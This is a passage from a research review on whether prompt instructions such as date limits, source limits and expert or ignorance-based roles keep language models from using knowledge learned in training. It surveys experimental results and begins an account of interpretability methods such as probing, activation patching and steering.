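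| Place of the date limit | Quarters answered | Quarters refused | Correct on whether growth exceeded 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 50 | 1 | 98.0% |
| User's message only | 18 | 32 | 66.7% |
| Both | 13 | 38 | 69.2% |

Lopez-Lira and colleagues conclude that such instructions fail in practice. The first row supports this, since the model was as accurate as it was for years before 2010. In the other two rows, the model mostly refused, which is a reasonable way to follow the instruction but useless to someone who wants forecasts. The paper compares the 98.0% with 40% for quarters after the model's training ended, but there were only about six such quarters.

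In another test, the model had to give the S&P 500 share index for each day and was told to use nothing from after the day before. Its average error was 0.81%, compared with 0.61% without that instruction. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the index usually moves little in a day and the model could still use the previous day's value. The direction of the change is more informative. The model got it right for 69.6% of days in its training period, but only 42.2% of later days.

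Lopez-Lira and colleagues also argue that no forecast made under a date limit can prove that the limit worked. The researcher wants to know what the model would have answered if its training had ended at the chosen date, but a model can give the same answer whether or not it remembers the outcome. A correct forecast could come from skill or memory, and a wrong one could be a real forecasting error or come from a model that remembers the outcome and imitates what people expected at the time.

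The argument is sound for a single forecast, but a large group of forecasts can still reveal leakage. Accuracy of 98% on economic growth is too high for a forecaster who knows nothing after 2010, as the paper accepts. Moderate accuracy is harder to interpret because it could come from leakage or forecasting skill. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) avoids this problem by testing models only on figures that are not yet public.

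Beyond forecasts, hindsight can also change how a model classifies a source, even when the source contains everything the model needs. Lopez-Lira and colleagues give the example of a 2007 article about housing that a reader at the time might have called optimistic. A model that has learned about the 2008 financial crisis might call it negative. Asking for all the "risks" in a company's 2007 call with investors has the same weakness, because later events affect what looks like a risk.

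Gao, Jiang and Yan, in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025), developed a way to test whether remembered outcomes affect a model's forecasts. They gave Llama-3.3-70B only a company's name, its stock symbol and a date, and asked whether the share price went up or down that day. The model could also answer "unknown". They defined its recall as

recall = P(up) + P(down)

where P is the probability that the model gives to each word. For Kodak on 29 July 2020, the day after the company announced a large government loan, the model put the probability of "up" at about 0.9999. The price had risen by as much as 318% that day. Recall was high for many dates in the training period, but for 2024, after that period ended, it was below 0.0001 in all 7,806 cases.

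The researchers then had the model judge from news headlines whether a share price would rise. Across 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023, its judgements predicted the next day's returns better where its recall was higher. A one-standard-deviation increase in recall strengthened the relationship between judgements and returns by about 32%. These prompts had no date limit, so the result measures the problem that a limit is meant to solve.

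The effect may also have another explanation, because days that the model remembers well are often days of dramatic news, when headlines may predict prices better anyway. Gao and colleagues point out that the effect disappeared in 2024, but recall was almost zero for every company by then, so there was hardly any variation to test. More convincingly, they found that the model's answers to the recall question, which included no headline, also predicted returns, so that information must have come from training.

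A stronger instruction can make a backtest less useful. In *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026), Li, Wang and Ma had eleven small models trade a US share fund over 2010–2020 and again over 2025, which came after their training. A good backtest should rank the models in roughly the same order as the later period does. With an ordinary warning against using future information, the average correlation between the two rankings was 0.779, where 1 means identical rankings. A stronger warning reduced it to 0.482. The stronger warning raised some models' results and lowered others', so it did not simply remove a shared advantage. The researchers ran each condition only once, and markets in 2025 may have suited different models, but the test does not support the idea that a firmer date limit makes old data safe to use.

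Leakage is not inevitable on old data, however. In *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026), Izadyar had GPT-4o judge whether economic announcements would strengthen or weaken a currency. The prompt gave the figures but left out the date. When asked, GPT-4o guessed the year of the announcement correctly only 5.6% of the time. Izadyar also compared it with GPT-3.5, whose training ended two years earlier. GPT-4o gained no significant advantage in the two years that only its training covered, although two years is a short period for detecting one.

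## What naming an expert role changes

The insurer's prompt for flood claims begins, "You are an experienced claims assessor for a property insurer." A line like this could change the tone and format of the reply, for example by making it read like a letter from an insurance company. It could raise accuracy by helping the model recall or apply what it learned about insurance. It could also confine the model to the standards of one field, so that it uses the insurance meaning of "flood" and disregards what the word means in a weather report.

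People who use a role to keep outside knowledge out of a task are relying on the role to confine the model to one field. Researchers have often measured how roles affect style and accuracy, but they have hardly studied whether roles confine the model in this way. Even if an insurance role worked perfectly, it would only confine the model to knowledge of insurance. The model could still use insurers' usual definition of a flood, which is also outside knowledge if the policy defines the word differently.

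### Accuracy on factual questions

In an early large test, no role named in the prompt improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount. Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2024), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, gave models from four open families 2,410 questions from MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. Each prompt named either no role or one of 162, such as lawyer or mother. Most roles made no difference to accuracy, and a few lowered it. Accuracy was slightly higher with roles that matched the question's subject than with other roles.

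Accuracy rose considerably when the researchers picked the best role for each question after seeing the results. But their methods for choosing a role in advance often did no better than choosing at random. With 162 attempts at a question that has four options, at least one will often be right by luck, so the roles may have added little more than random variation.

Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, ranked a different set of 162 roles on seven models, including GPT-4. The most favourable case was psychology questions, where the psychologist role came first and the prompt without a role came third. The psychologist fell to 20th on all social-science questions and to 56th on the whole of MMLU, where having no role came first. Having no role also came first on health questions, where the medical roles ranked about 59th on average. Ranks can exaggerate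 small differences, though. GPT-4's best and worst roles were less than five percentage points apart when averaged over three sets of questions.

Later results are more mixed. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested nine open models on 27 tasks in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge. Expert roles helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. Llama-3.1-70B improved on 37% of tasks and got worse on none with moderately specialised roles, such as "expert in ancient history". Gemma-2-27B improved on 11% of tasks and got worse on 22% with very narrow roles, such as "expert in Minoan civilization".

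Irrelevant details did more damage. Adding a name or a line such as "Your favorite color is green" lowered performance by almost 30 points in the worst case. The researchers always used the worst result among twelve names or six colours, so a typical detail does less harm. Even so, there is no good reason to add a name and life story to a claims assessor role.

*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviews several such evaluations and describes the effects on accuracy as small, uneven and hard to predict. One of those evaluations, a 2025 report by Basil and colleagues, is subtitled "Expert personas don't improve factual accuracy".

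Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found a clearer loss of accuracy in six models, most of which had 7 or 8 billion parameters. In their main comparison, accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6% without a role to 68.0% with the shortest role description and 66.3% with the longest. They also asked Mistral-7B for the probability of rolling at least 3 with two dice. Without a role, it correctly answered 35/36. When given the role of a mathematics expert, it counted nine outcomes with a total below 3, although there is only one.

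Hu and colleagues suggest that a role shifts a model toward following instructions and away from recalling facts, but they did not test this directly. With expert roles, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on social-science questions dropped from 77.3% to 21.8%. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so the roles probably disrupted how the model gave its answers as well as its recall.

The same problem can make a role look much better than it is. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Khan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) combined roles with step-by-step reasoning in 20 models and reported gains of up to 44 points. That figure matches Gemma3-12b's gain on five-option algebra problems, where its score rose from 23.2% with step-by-step reasoning alone to 67.3% with a role added. Guessing would score about 20%, yet the same model solved over 85% of school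 arithmetic problems without a role, so the low algebra score probably reflects a problem with its answer format or with the scoring.

Their other results were mixed. On elementary science questions, adding a role to step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4.1's score from 87.2% to 94.4% but lowered Phi4-14b's from 64.6% to 40.0%.

### Depth, clarity and obedience to rules

Roles have a more consistent effect on how a model writes. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open-ended questions on subjects such as medicine, law and finance. Another model scored the answers from 1 to 5 without being shown which prompt had produced each one.

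| Prompt | Accuracy | Expert depth | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 4.054 | 3.638 | 4.896 |
| General expert in the field | 4.052 | 3.823 | 4.716 |
| Specialist role chosen for the question | 4.005 | 3.923 | 4.550 |

Roles made answers deeper but less clear, and barely changed their accuracy. The specialist roles slightly raised the overall score on requests for advice, from 4.376 to 4.403, but lowered it on requests for an explanation, from 4.435 to 4.319. Xiao and colleagues suggest that people asking for advice benefit from an expert's caution and structure, while people asking how something works want plain language.

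Answers with specialist roles were also longer, and a grader may mistake length for depth. Ji and colleagues checked this in a larger experiment with eight models. They took requests from real conversations in which the user had assigned a role, and compared each with a version without the role. With the role, expert depth rose significantly in six models, but not in Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Llama-3.3-70B. Among the Qwen models, the gain was 0.97 points on a five-point scale, but 0.46 among answers of similar length, so length explains only part of the improvement.

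In the same experiment by Ji and colleagues, however, roles made every model break explicit rules more often. Each request included rules that a program could check, such as writing exactly eight sentences, avoiding certain words or ending with a fixed phrase. GPT-5.4 obeyed all the rules in a request 78.4% of the time without a role and 58.3% with one, while Gemini 3 Flash fell from 89.4% to 60.1%. Differences in length did not explain the decline.

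Hu and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that roles help a model follow a requested format and tone. They relied on overall scores from a grading model, so an answer that looked professional could score well even if it broke an exact rule. They also found that a "Safety Monitor" role raised a model's refusal rate for harmful requests from 53.2% to 70.9% on one test. A role can evidently strengthen the behaviour it calls for while making the model less likely to follow unrelated rules.

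### Does a role confine the model to its field?

Luz de Araujo and colleagues compared models cast as experts from the right field, a related field and an unrelated field. In many tasks, all three performed about equally well, and each step closer to the right field raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points on average. This suggests that a role doesn't confine a model to one field. If it did, a model cast as a legal expert should do much worse at algebra than one cast as an algebra expert.

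This result doesn't prove that a role can never confine a model, because a real lawyer may be good at algebra and the prompts didn't tell the model to set other knowledge aside. But it gives no reason to expect that the role "claims assessor" will keep out the everyday meaning of "flood".

A role can even widen the range of knowledge a model uses. In one experiment, Ji and colleagues asked a model for computer code to predict sepsis in patients with brain and spinal injuries. Without a role, the model described a generic method. When the request included "as a data scientist", it suggested more specialised statistical techniques and also warned that giving a lot of fluid, a standard treatment for sepsis, can cause dangerous brain swelling in some of these patients. A data scientist might not have that medical knowledge. The answer's score for expert depth rose from 1.0 to 4.2.

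A warning that appears in none of the documents improves the answer to an open-ended task, but under a source limit it would be leakage. Some of the expert depth that earns higher scores in these studies is field knowledge that the user did not supply. Khan and colleagues request it in their prompt: "Use your knowledge as an expert [Role]". An insurer who wants a judgement on the policy alone wants that knowledge left out, even if the insurer's prompt also begins by naming an expert.

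Ji and colleagues also measured something close to stated leakage by scoring whether an answer contained specific real-world details, such as statistics or citations, that the prompt or conversation did not support. In the largest Qwen model, 7.3% of the answers with a role failed this check, most often because of unsupported statistics or named institutions.

Roles changed this score only slightly, and GPT-5.4's score improved a little. Among the Qwen models, the difference disappeared after the researchers controlled for answer length. Roles probably add such details mainly by making answers longer, so asking for a verdict and a reason in one or two sentences should prevent much of the increase. But the check did not distinguish details the model invented from those it learned in training, and it could not detect outside knowledge that influenced an answer without appearing in it.

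Hu and colleagues found that roles damage recall, but a model that recalls facts badly is not necessarily more likely to follow a document. The model given the mathematics expert role was still answering from its training when it miscounted the dice, only less accurately.

Nearly all the accuracy tests ask questions that the model has to answer from learned knowledge, so using that knowledge is correct. These tests can show whether a role makes a model better at recalling facts, but not whether it makes leakage more or less likely.

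### A role and a source limit in the same prompt

To find out how the two instructions work together, a researcher would need sources that contradict the model's training and four versions of the prompt: with neither instruction, with the role only, with the source limit only and with both. If A is adherence under each version, then

change in the role's effect = (A_both − A_limit) − (A_role − A_neither)

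Suppose a role raised adherence from 40% to 45% without a source limit, but lowered it from 70% to 65% with one. The difference between the two effects would be −10 points, and an insurer using a source limit would do better to leave the role out. These figures are invented, because no published experiment appears to have measured the joint effect of an expert role and a source limit.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues came closest to testing whether an expert role keeps outside knowledge out. One of their tasks has 1,000 questions about passages in which people's names have been changed. For example, a passage attributes the song "True Colors" to J.Y. Park, and the question asks who first sang it, "assuming the context is true". Expert roles improved performance or did no harm in all nine models.

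This is mildly reassuring, but every prompt included the phrase about the context, so the experiment does not show how a role changes the effect of a source limit. The roles were also unusual. The standard one was an expert in "applying contextual information", and another model wrote the rest from examples, one of which describes an expert who applies information from a passage "even if it contradicts your prior knowledge". That role is practically a source limit itself, whereas "experienced claims assessor" refers to knowledge from outside the documents.

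Zhou and colleagues tested all four combinations of two changes to a prompt: presenting the passage as Bob's words and adding an instruction to read it. However, they gave the role to Bob, the source of the passage, rather than to the model. When the prompt already presented the passage as Bob's words, adding the instruction made GPT-3.5 revert to memorized answers only slightly less often. Using both changes still gave the best result on 23 of 24 measures for that model.

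*Know Or Not* (2025) includes a prompt that brings this idea closer to a role definition. It tells the model to respond as if it were a person whose opinions appear in the supplied facts, and to add no opinions beyond them. Here the role and the source limit both direct the model to the supplied material, because that material contains the person's views, whereas a claims assessor's expertise goes well beyond one policy.

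Ji and colleagues' results suggest that an ordinary expert role could weaken a source limit. The declines were largest for rules that apply throughout the text, such as forbidden words, and smaller for rules about titles and section labels. Like a forbidden-word rule, a source limit applies to every sentence. Google Cloud's warning that its models sometimes ignore other instructions in order to maintain a persona also supports this possibility.

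But a source limit may be easier to combine with the role than a ban on certain words, which has nothing to do with an expert's work, because a claims assessor is supposed to apply the policy as written. An insurer could make the role fit the source limit better by describing the task instead of the assessor's experience, for example, "You check whether losses meet the written terms of a policy." This sets a professional tone without inviting the model to use what experienced assessors know, although its effect on leakage is also untested.

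## Roles defined by what they do not know

Suppose the insurer rewrites its flood clause and wants to know how customers will read it. It could ask a model to play a householder who has never heard of flood insurance and say whether the clause covers a wet garden. The answer is useful only if the model leaves out nearly everything it has learned about insurance.

Roles defined by what they do not know are the most direct test of whether a role definition can keep a model from using outside knowledge. A claims assessor may know almost anything about floods, so a stray fact about insurance practice fits that role, but it breaks the role of a householder who isn't supposed to know it. The tester can also ask the question again without the role to find out whether the model had the knowledge.

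### Characters who don't know their own future

The first tests that set a role at a particular point in time used characters from novels. In *TIMECHARA*, Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2024) had models play 14 characters from series such as *Harry Potter* and *The Hunger Games*, each at a stated moment in the story. For example, Harry Potter in his first year at school should not be able to name his wife, because he marries much later.

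The prompt was stricter than most role definitions. It named the character, the book and the moment, and told the model not to mention "any fact that is future to the period". GPT-4o passed only 46% of 200 questions about later events, compared with 90% of questions about past events that the character had witnessed.

In some of these failures, the model may have accepted a fact from the question rather than recalled it from memory. Half of the questions about the future described the event they asked about, for example by asking first-year Harry how he felt when he and Ron took the enchanted car to school.

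GPT-4o's score on later events rose sharply, to 94.5%, when a separate step dated the event first. The model identified the book and chapter that the question was about, and if they came after the character's moment, the program added a note to the prompt telling the character not to answer. The model's score on witnessed events fell to 83% because it sometimes dated events wrongly. It could evidently work out that an event lay in the future, but often failed to do so while speaking as Harry.

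### Recognising a boundary and respecting it

*CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) measured these two abilities separately. Six models played 40 real and fictional characters, including Shakespeare, Confucius and Don Quixote, from five cultural regions.

A yes/no question tested whether the model recognised the boundary of its character's knowledge. Shakespeare, for example, should answer "No" when asked whether he knows Beth Harmon, the chess prodigy in the television drama *The Queen's Gambit*. A multiple-choice question in a separate conversation tested whether the model respected that boundary. The question was who taught Beth Harmon to play chess, and the correct choice among the five options was "I cannot answer that question."

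| Model | Recognised the boundary | Declined to answer | Recognised it but answered anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.3% | 18.9% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.9% | 45.2% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 94.0% | 64.4% | 33.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 37.5% | 52.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 87.8% | 41.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% | 59.5% | 24.7% |

A correct answer could be a guess, so Han and colleagues checked whether the model had the forbidden fact. They selected cases where the model, asked about someone its character could not know, first denied knowing the person and then chose the true answer. They then had the model play that person, for example asking it as Beth Harmon, "Who taught you how to play chess?" GPT-5.5 answered correctly in 510 of its 519 cases, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in all 388 of its cases. Both models also answered at least 95% of these questions correctly with no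 role. They clearly had the facts and used them in a role that should have excluded them.

GPT-4o behaved differently, though the table doesn't show it. The reported rates imply that it denied knowing the person and then answered anyway about 570 times, but chose the true answer in only 60 of those cases. Picking at random among the four answers other than declining would have been right about a quarter of the time. GPT-4o seems to have avoided the true answer, perhaps to play a Shakespeare who guesses wrongly. It declined less often than GPT-5.5 but disclosed far fewer facts, so the rate of declining is a poor measure of leakage.

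The prompt may explain many of the failures, because it included no instruction to decline when the character would not know. Its instructions were to give "the answer that [the character] would most likely provide", but also to "select the correct answer". For the question about chess lessons, the second instruction favours the true answer, that the custodian of an orphanage taught her.

GPT-5.5 recognised the boundary but answered anyway on 87.8% of the questions about unknown people, compared with only 4.5% of those about modern inventions. It mostly abandoned the role when a correct answer was available, as in the question about Beth Harmon, which has a true answer among the options. It kept to the role on questions about inventions, where leaving it would have been absurd. A typical one asked Shakespeare what he does when his smartphone battery dies, which nobody can answer without assuming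 that he has a phone.

GPT-4o declined the chess question 80.6% of the time when it had first answered "Do you know Beth Harmon?" in the same conversation, compared with 10.4% when it had not. Han and colleagues warn that the model may only have been staying consistent with its earlier "No". Even so, the gain resembles the one Asai and colleagues got by having a model restate its date limit before answering.

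### Playing someone less able

The role of a child is defined by limited ability as well as limited knowledge. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) compared models with 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades four to six who had taken a reading test. The prompt told the model to answer "as a typical 10-11 year old student would" and added that the student may not always answer correctly.

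The real pupils averaged 0.687, where 1 means every answer is right. In the role of a pupil, GPT-5.4 averaged 0.974 and Gemini 3.7 Flash 0.985. The smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 0.958, slightly closer to the real pupils. The models' scores bunched near the top, so even random guessing, which averaged 0.378, produced a spread of scores more like the pupils' than any model did.

Asking directly for mistakes worked for only one of the two models tested. Balog and Bakken told both models to play a below-average reader who gets only about two questions in three right. Llama-3.3-70B stayed 0.277 from the pupils' average, almost exactly as far as before. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's distance fell from 0.285 to 0.073.

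The paper's own method limits the information the model has. The model first reads the text and writes down at most four facts from it. The program then removes the text, so the model has to answer from those facts. With this method, GPT-5.4's distance from the pupils' average fell from 0.287 to 0.129, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's fell from 0.285 to 0.031. Keeping four random facts from a list of twelve worked about as well as keeping the ones the model judged most important, so the improvement came mainly from reducing the amount of information.

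But the models made many of their mistakes on questions that pupils did not find hard. Two separate groups of real pupils found largely the same questions hard, with a correlation of 0.895. With the four-fact limit, GPT-5.4's correlation with the pupils was only 0.224, slightly lower than without the limit. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) describes a similar result from earlier work, in which prompts meant to weaken a model lowered its scores without reliably producing the errors that learners make.

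In the reading test, the models failed to hold back their reading skill rather than outside knowledge, since the answers were in the text. This matters to an insurer who wants a householder's view of a clause, because a householder might miss a condition in the third paragraph that a model finds at once.

Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, tested whether models can keep up a particular error. A pupil who works out 82 − 25 as 63 has probably subtracted the smaller digit from the larger one in each column. A hint about borrowing from the tens should help this pupil more than a hint about something else. The researchers had seven models play students with wrong answers and gave them one of three kinds of feedback. They then calculated

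selective flip score = F_T − (F_M + F_G) / 2

Here F_T is how often the simulated student switches to the right answer after feedback on its actual misconception, F_M is how often it switches after feedback on a different misconception, and F_G is how often it switches after being told only that its answer is wrong. The score is 1 if the student responds only to feedback on its actual misconception and 0 if it responds equally to all feedback.

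No model scored above 0.14. On the arithmetic problems, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, corrected itself 96% of the time after the right hint, 94% after the wrong hint and 93% after no hint. In one case, the simulated student gave 13 as the solution to |x + 1| = −14. The teacher's feedback was about splitting up the expression inside the bars, which was not the student's mistake. The model replied that it had forgotten that an absolute value can never be negative. The teacher had not mentioned this fact, which was the key to the problem.

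The scores may exaggerate the problem. The prompt told the model that it was a student who believed the wrong answer, but did not describe the misconception. Real students might also rethink an answer after any criticism, and the study did not include any for comparison. However, Do and colleagues had the models explain the wrong answer before the teacher replied. Several of the stronger models gave explanations that fitted the misconception well, then dropped it after any kind of feedback. Training on examples of the desired behaviour raised one small model's score on the arithmetic problems by 0.555, so models can learn to keep up an error better than they did with these prompts.

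### Denying knowledge while using it

All these tests can show when a role breaks down because they have right answers. Leakage is harder to detect in an opinion. When a model playing a householder rates the safety of an unfamiliar cleaning product, its outside knowledge can easily affect the rating without being mentioned.

*Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this. The researchers, a different team from the one that swapped answer keys, chose obscure but real items in six areas, such as food supplements, household chemicals and brands. For each one, they invented a fake item with a similar name. The fake version of psyllium husk, a fibre supplement, was "Psyllyer humb".

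Somebody who has never heard of either has no more reason to approve of psyllium husk than of Psyllyer humb. Both names suggest the same sort of product, and a person who tends to give cautious ratings will be cautious about both. These influences should therefore cancel out when the researchers calculate

d = rating of the real item − rating of its twin

If the average of d is not zero, something about the real name has affected the rating. The cause could be the model's knowledge of the item or a difference between the names themselves, so the quality of the twins matters a great deal.

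The experiment ran as follows.

1. The researchers sorted the real items by whether published sources gave a favourable or an unfavourable account of them.
2. They generated 1,158 possible twins and discarded the 697 that at least one of the tested models claimed to recognise. The final set had 88 favourable and 90 unfavourable pairs.
3. They described a person with little knowledge of the subject, and added a sentence saying that this person had never heard of the item in question.
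4. Five models from OpenAI and Google, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash, rated the items and the twins in this role on a scale from 1 to 7.

In a separate run with 24 of the real items, the researchers asked the person directly whether they knew the item. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash each answered 96 such questions and never claimed to know one. Since the prompt had just said that the person had never heard of the item, the model only had to repeat that to deny knowing it.

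Yet the models rated the favourable real items 0.32 points higher than their twins on average, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 0.41. All five models did this, by 0.19 to 0.41 points, and 72 of the 88 items scored above their twins. The effect is small on a seven-point scale. When the models played an expert who could use any knowledge, favourable items scored at least 2.8 points higher than unfavourable ones. But an average difference of 0.32 points could change which of two similar products scores higher in a simulated survey.

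Denying knowledge of an item just before rating it didn't remove the effect. In another version, the prompt described the person as knowing little but did not mention the item. The favourable real items still scored 0.39 points above their twins when the person was first asked about the item and said they did not know it, compared with 0.47 when the question came after the rating. In *CHARM*, a preceding "No" made GPT-4o much more likely to decline, but a model that has to give a number cannot decline, and its outside knowledge can still affect that number.

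#### Why the sign changes

The unfavourable items showed two opposite effects. Real household chemicals and food additives, taken together, scored 0.36 points below their twins, while real brands and civic organisations scored 0.44 points above theirs. Averaged together, the unfavourable items scored only 0.08 points above their twins, with an interval that included zero, which on its own would suggest no leakage.

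Lee and colleagues connect this with the difference between the questions. The question about household chemicals was how safe they are to use around the home, so knowledge of a hazard should lower the rating. The question about brands was how likely the person would be to buy from the company, and a real company with a bad record may still seem a better choice than a name that belongs to no company.

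They separated the two influences with a simple calculation. If a real name sounds familiar, that should raise ratings of favourable and unfavourable items alike. If the item's record leaks in, it should raise the favourable ones and lower the unfavourable ones. Assuming that each influence is equally strong in both groups,

familiarity = (d_fav + d_unfav) / 2

record = (d_fav − d_unfav) / 2

where d_fav and d_unfav are the average differences for favourable and unfavourable items.

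| Kind of item | d_fav | d_unfav | Familiarity | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household chemicals | +0.285 | −0.565 | −0.140 | +0.425 |
| Food additives | +0.505 | −0.153 | +0.176 | +0.329 |
| Skincare | +0.315 | +0.162 | +0.238 | +0.077 |
| Supplements | +0.328 | +0.184 | +0.256 | +0.072 |
| Brands | +0.505 | +0.631 | +0.568 | −0.063 |
| Civic organisations | +0.052 | +0.244 | +0.148 | −0.096 |

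Ratings of chemicals mostly followed the chemicals' records, while ratings of brands mostly followed familiarity. The explanation is plausible but unproven. The researchers grouped the items this way only after seeing that the average was near zero. Each kind of item also had its own question, so the items themselves might have caused the difference. Asking both questions about the same items could settle this.

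#### How good the twins are

The invented twins are the weakest part of the design. An invented name can differ from a real one in ways unrelated to stored knowledge. "Psyllium" looks like a botanical name and "husk" is an English word, so a person who had never heard of psyllium husk might still trust it more than Psyllyer humb. The twins also tended to split into a different number of tokens than the real names, and the difference was slightly larger than the researchers' target allowed.

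The form of a name affected the ratings. With no role in the prompt, the models rated the twins of favourable items 0.79 points higher than the twins of unfavourable ones, although none of the twins are real products. Comparing each item with its own twin should remove most of this effect, but not the effect of any hint that only the real name contains.

The same models screened the twins for familiarity and later gave the ratings, and each real item had only one twin. A better test would use several twins per item and screen them with other models.

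The study did not include people who had never heard of the items, who would be the most useful comparison. If they also preferred the real names by 0.3 points, the models would be simulating ignorance well. Dangerous household chemicals scored lower than invented ones, which is the clearest sign that a preference for real-sounding names isn't the whole explanation. Such a preference would not normally produce that result, though names that sound dangerous might.

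In other areas, too, models' statements about themselves are a weak guide to their behaviour. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) reports that prompts describing an attitude to risk changed what models said about themselves much more than their choices. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), models sometimes showed less of a trait in their behaviour where they had rated themselves higher on it. An insurer therefore learns little by asking its simulated householder, "Do you know what insurers usually mean by a flood?"

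### Implied boundaries and written ones

Models in these studies could often state the limits of a role's knowledge but then went beyond them. Whether this is good evidence about source limits depends on whether the prompt stated a rule. The *CHARM* prompt left the model to infer that Shakespeare should decline, and the first pupil prompt only implied that a child makes mistakes. A model that fails such a test may have understood the task differently. Canedo's strict prompt, which stated the restriction, stopped nearly all recall when the facts were missing, so GPT-5.5's 45.2% does not estimate how often it would obey a written source limit.

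Writing the rule down does not always solve the problem. It persisted in *TIMECHARA*, where the prompt banned future facts, and in the twin experiment, where the prompt stated, for each item, that the person did not know it. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, directly compared implied and written boundaries and tested some of the newest models.

In one of Zhang's scenes, a game character who knows no Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is in the warehouse. A companion then asks what they said. The model can translate the sentence, but the character cannot. Revealing the mirror's location would not be leakage, because that fact comes from the prompt rather than from training, but the model has to withhold it just as it would a fact from training.

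Each scene had a second version with a different object and place. Zhang counted how often a reply named the hidden fact from its own version and subtracted how often it named the other version's fact, which could only be a guess. When the prompt only listed the languages the character spoke, 11 open models named the hidden fact at a rate 66.7 percentage points above guessing. Adding a sentence that said the character did not speak the language lowered this by 32.7 points, but six models were still between 39 and 69 points above guessing. One reply said, "I can't understand a word they're saying," but then mentioned the parking lot.

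The leading commercial models did far better. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 never exceeded 1 point in the main tests, and Claude Opus 5.5 never exceeded 5.4. They passed on the information in about 99% of cases where the character could understand it, so their low scores didn't come from simply staying silent. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 26 points with only the list of languages, but fell to 3 when it had more time to reason.

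This is good evidence that a strong model can stay within a role's limits. It is also an easier case than the twin experiment, because the model can identify the one sentence in the prompt that the character must not use, whereas knowledge of a household chemical isn't written in the prompt.

The good results also depended on details that should not matter. In a related test about speech the character could not hear, Zhang changed all at once the instructions, the character description, the layout of the scene data and the question. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 0 to 21 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5's from 0.5 to 13, while the other four commercial models' scores stayed at or below 1.

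Zhang had four open models choose where a character would search for a hidden object, and changing the forbidden fact moved their choices by 49 to 63 points. The commercial models were not tested this way, so their good results cover only what a character says, whereas the twin experiment found leakage in ratings.

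## What happens inside the model when source and memory disagree

The experiments so far compared what models wrote under different prompts. Researchers with access to a model's internals can also examine the computation between prompt and answer to look for where the supplied material or the model's memory (what it learned in training) determines the result. Their findings help explain why a source limit usually reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it.

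### Tracing an answer to its source

A language model turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the numbers, which make up the model's internal activity. *Attention heads* carry information between tokens, such as from a supplied sentence to the end of a question. The feed-forward parts of each layer work on one token at a time and seem to hold many learned associations, such as the one between France and Paris. After the last layer, the model converts the activity at the final token into a probability for every possible next token.

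Suppose a prompt states that the capital of France is London and then asks what the capital is. Researchers have three main ways to find out why the model answers "London" or "Paris".

Researchers can **read the activity** inside the model. *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (2024) looks for activity that accompanies answers from the prompt and activity that accompanies answers from training. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, converted the activity after each layer into word probabilities, as if that layer were the last. In every model family they examined, the probabilities of the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the layers. Reading the activity can show that it contains information, but the model may not use that information to answer.

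Researchers can switch a component off by setting its output to zero, or replace its output with the one it produced for another prompt, which is called *activation patching*. If patching changes the answer, the component's output affects the answer.

They can also **steer** the model by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a direction, to its activity:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activity at one layer, v is the direction, and α sets how far to push along it. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, calculated v by taking a model's average activity on plain questions and subtracting its average activity when a contradictory passage came before the question. A positive α pushes the model towards memory, and a negative one towards the passage.

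### From competing components to a single control

Early studies looked for parts of the model that favour either its memory or the supplied source. In 2023, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick found attention heads that promoted the learned answer and others that promoted the supplied one. Minder, Du and colleagues reported in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) that changing those heads gave only limited control in both directions. Jin and colleagues had more success in 2024 by switching off a selected group of heads.

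Fouilhé and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Li, Chen and Tong in which heads switched between "memory" and "context" roles after a slight change in the degree of conflict between source and memory. A source limit therefore probably doesn't work by shutting down a part of the model that handles memory, since there may be no part that handles only memory.

Minder and colleagues looked for where the model represents which source it should use. Each prompt had a false statement as context, a question, and an instruction either to ignore the context or to use only the context, which is a source limit. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 2,048 such examples and counted a question as correct only if the model gave the answer it had learned in training when told to ignore the context, and the context's answer when told to use only the context.

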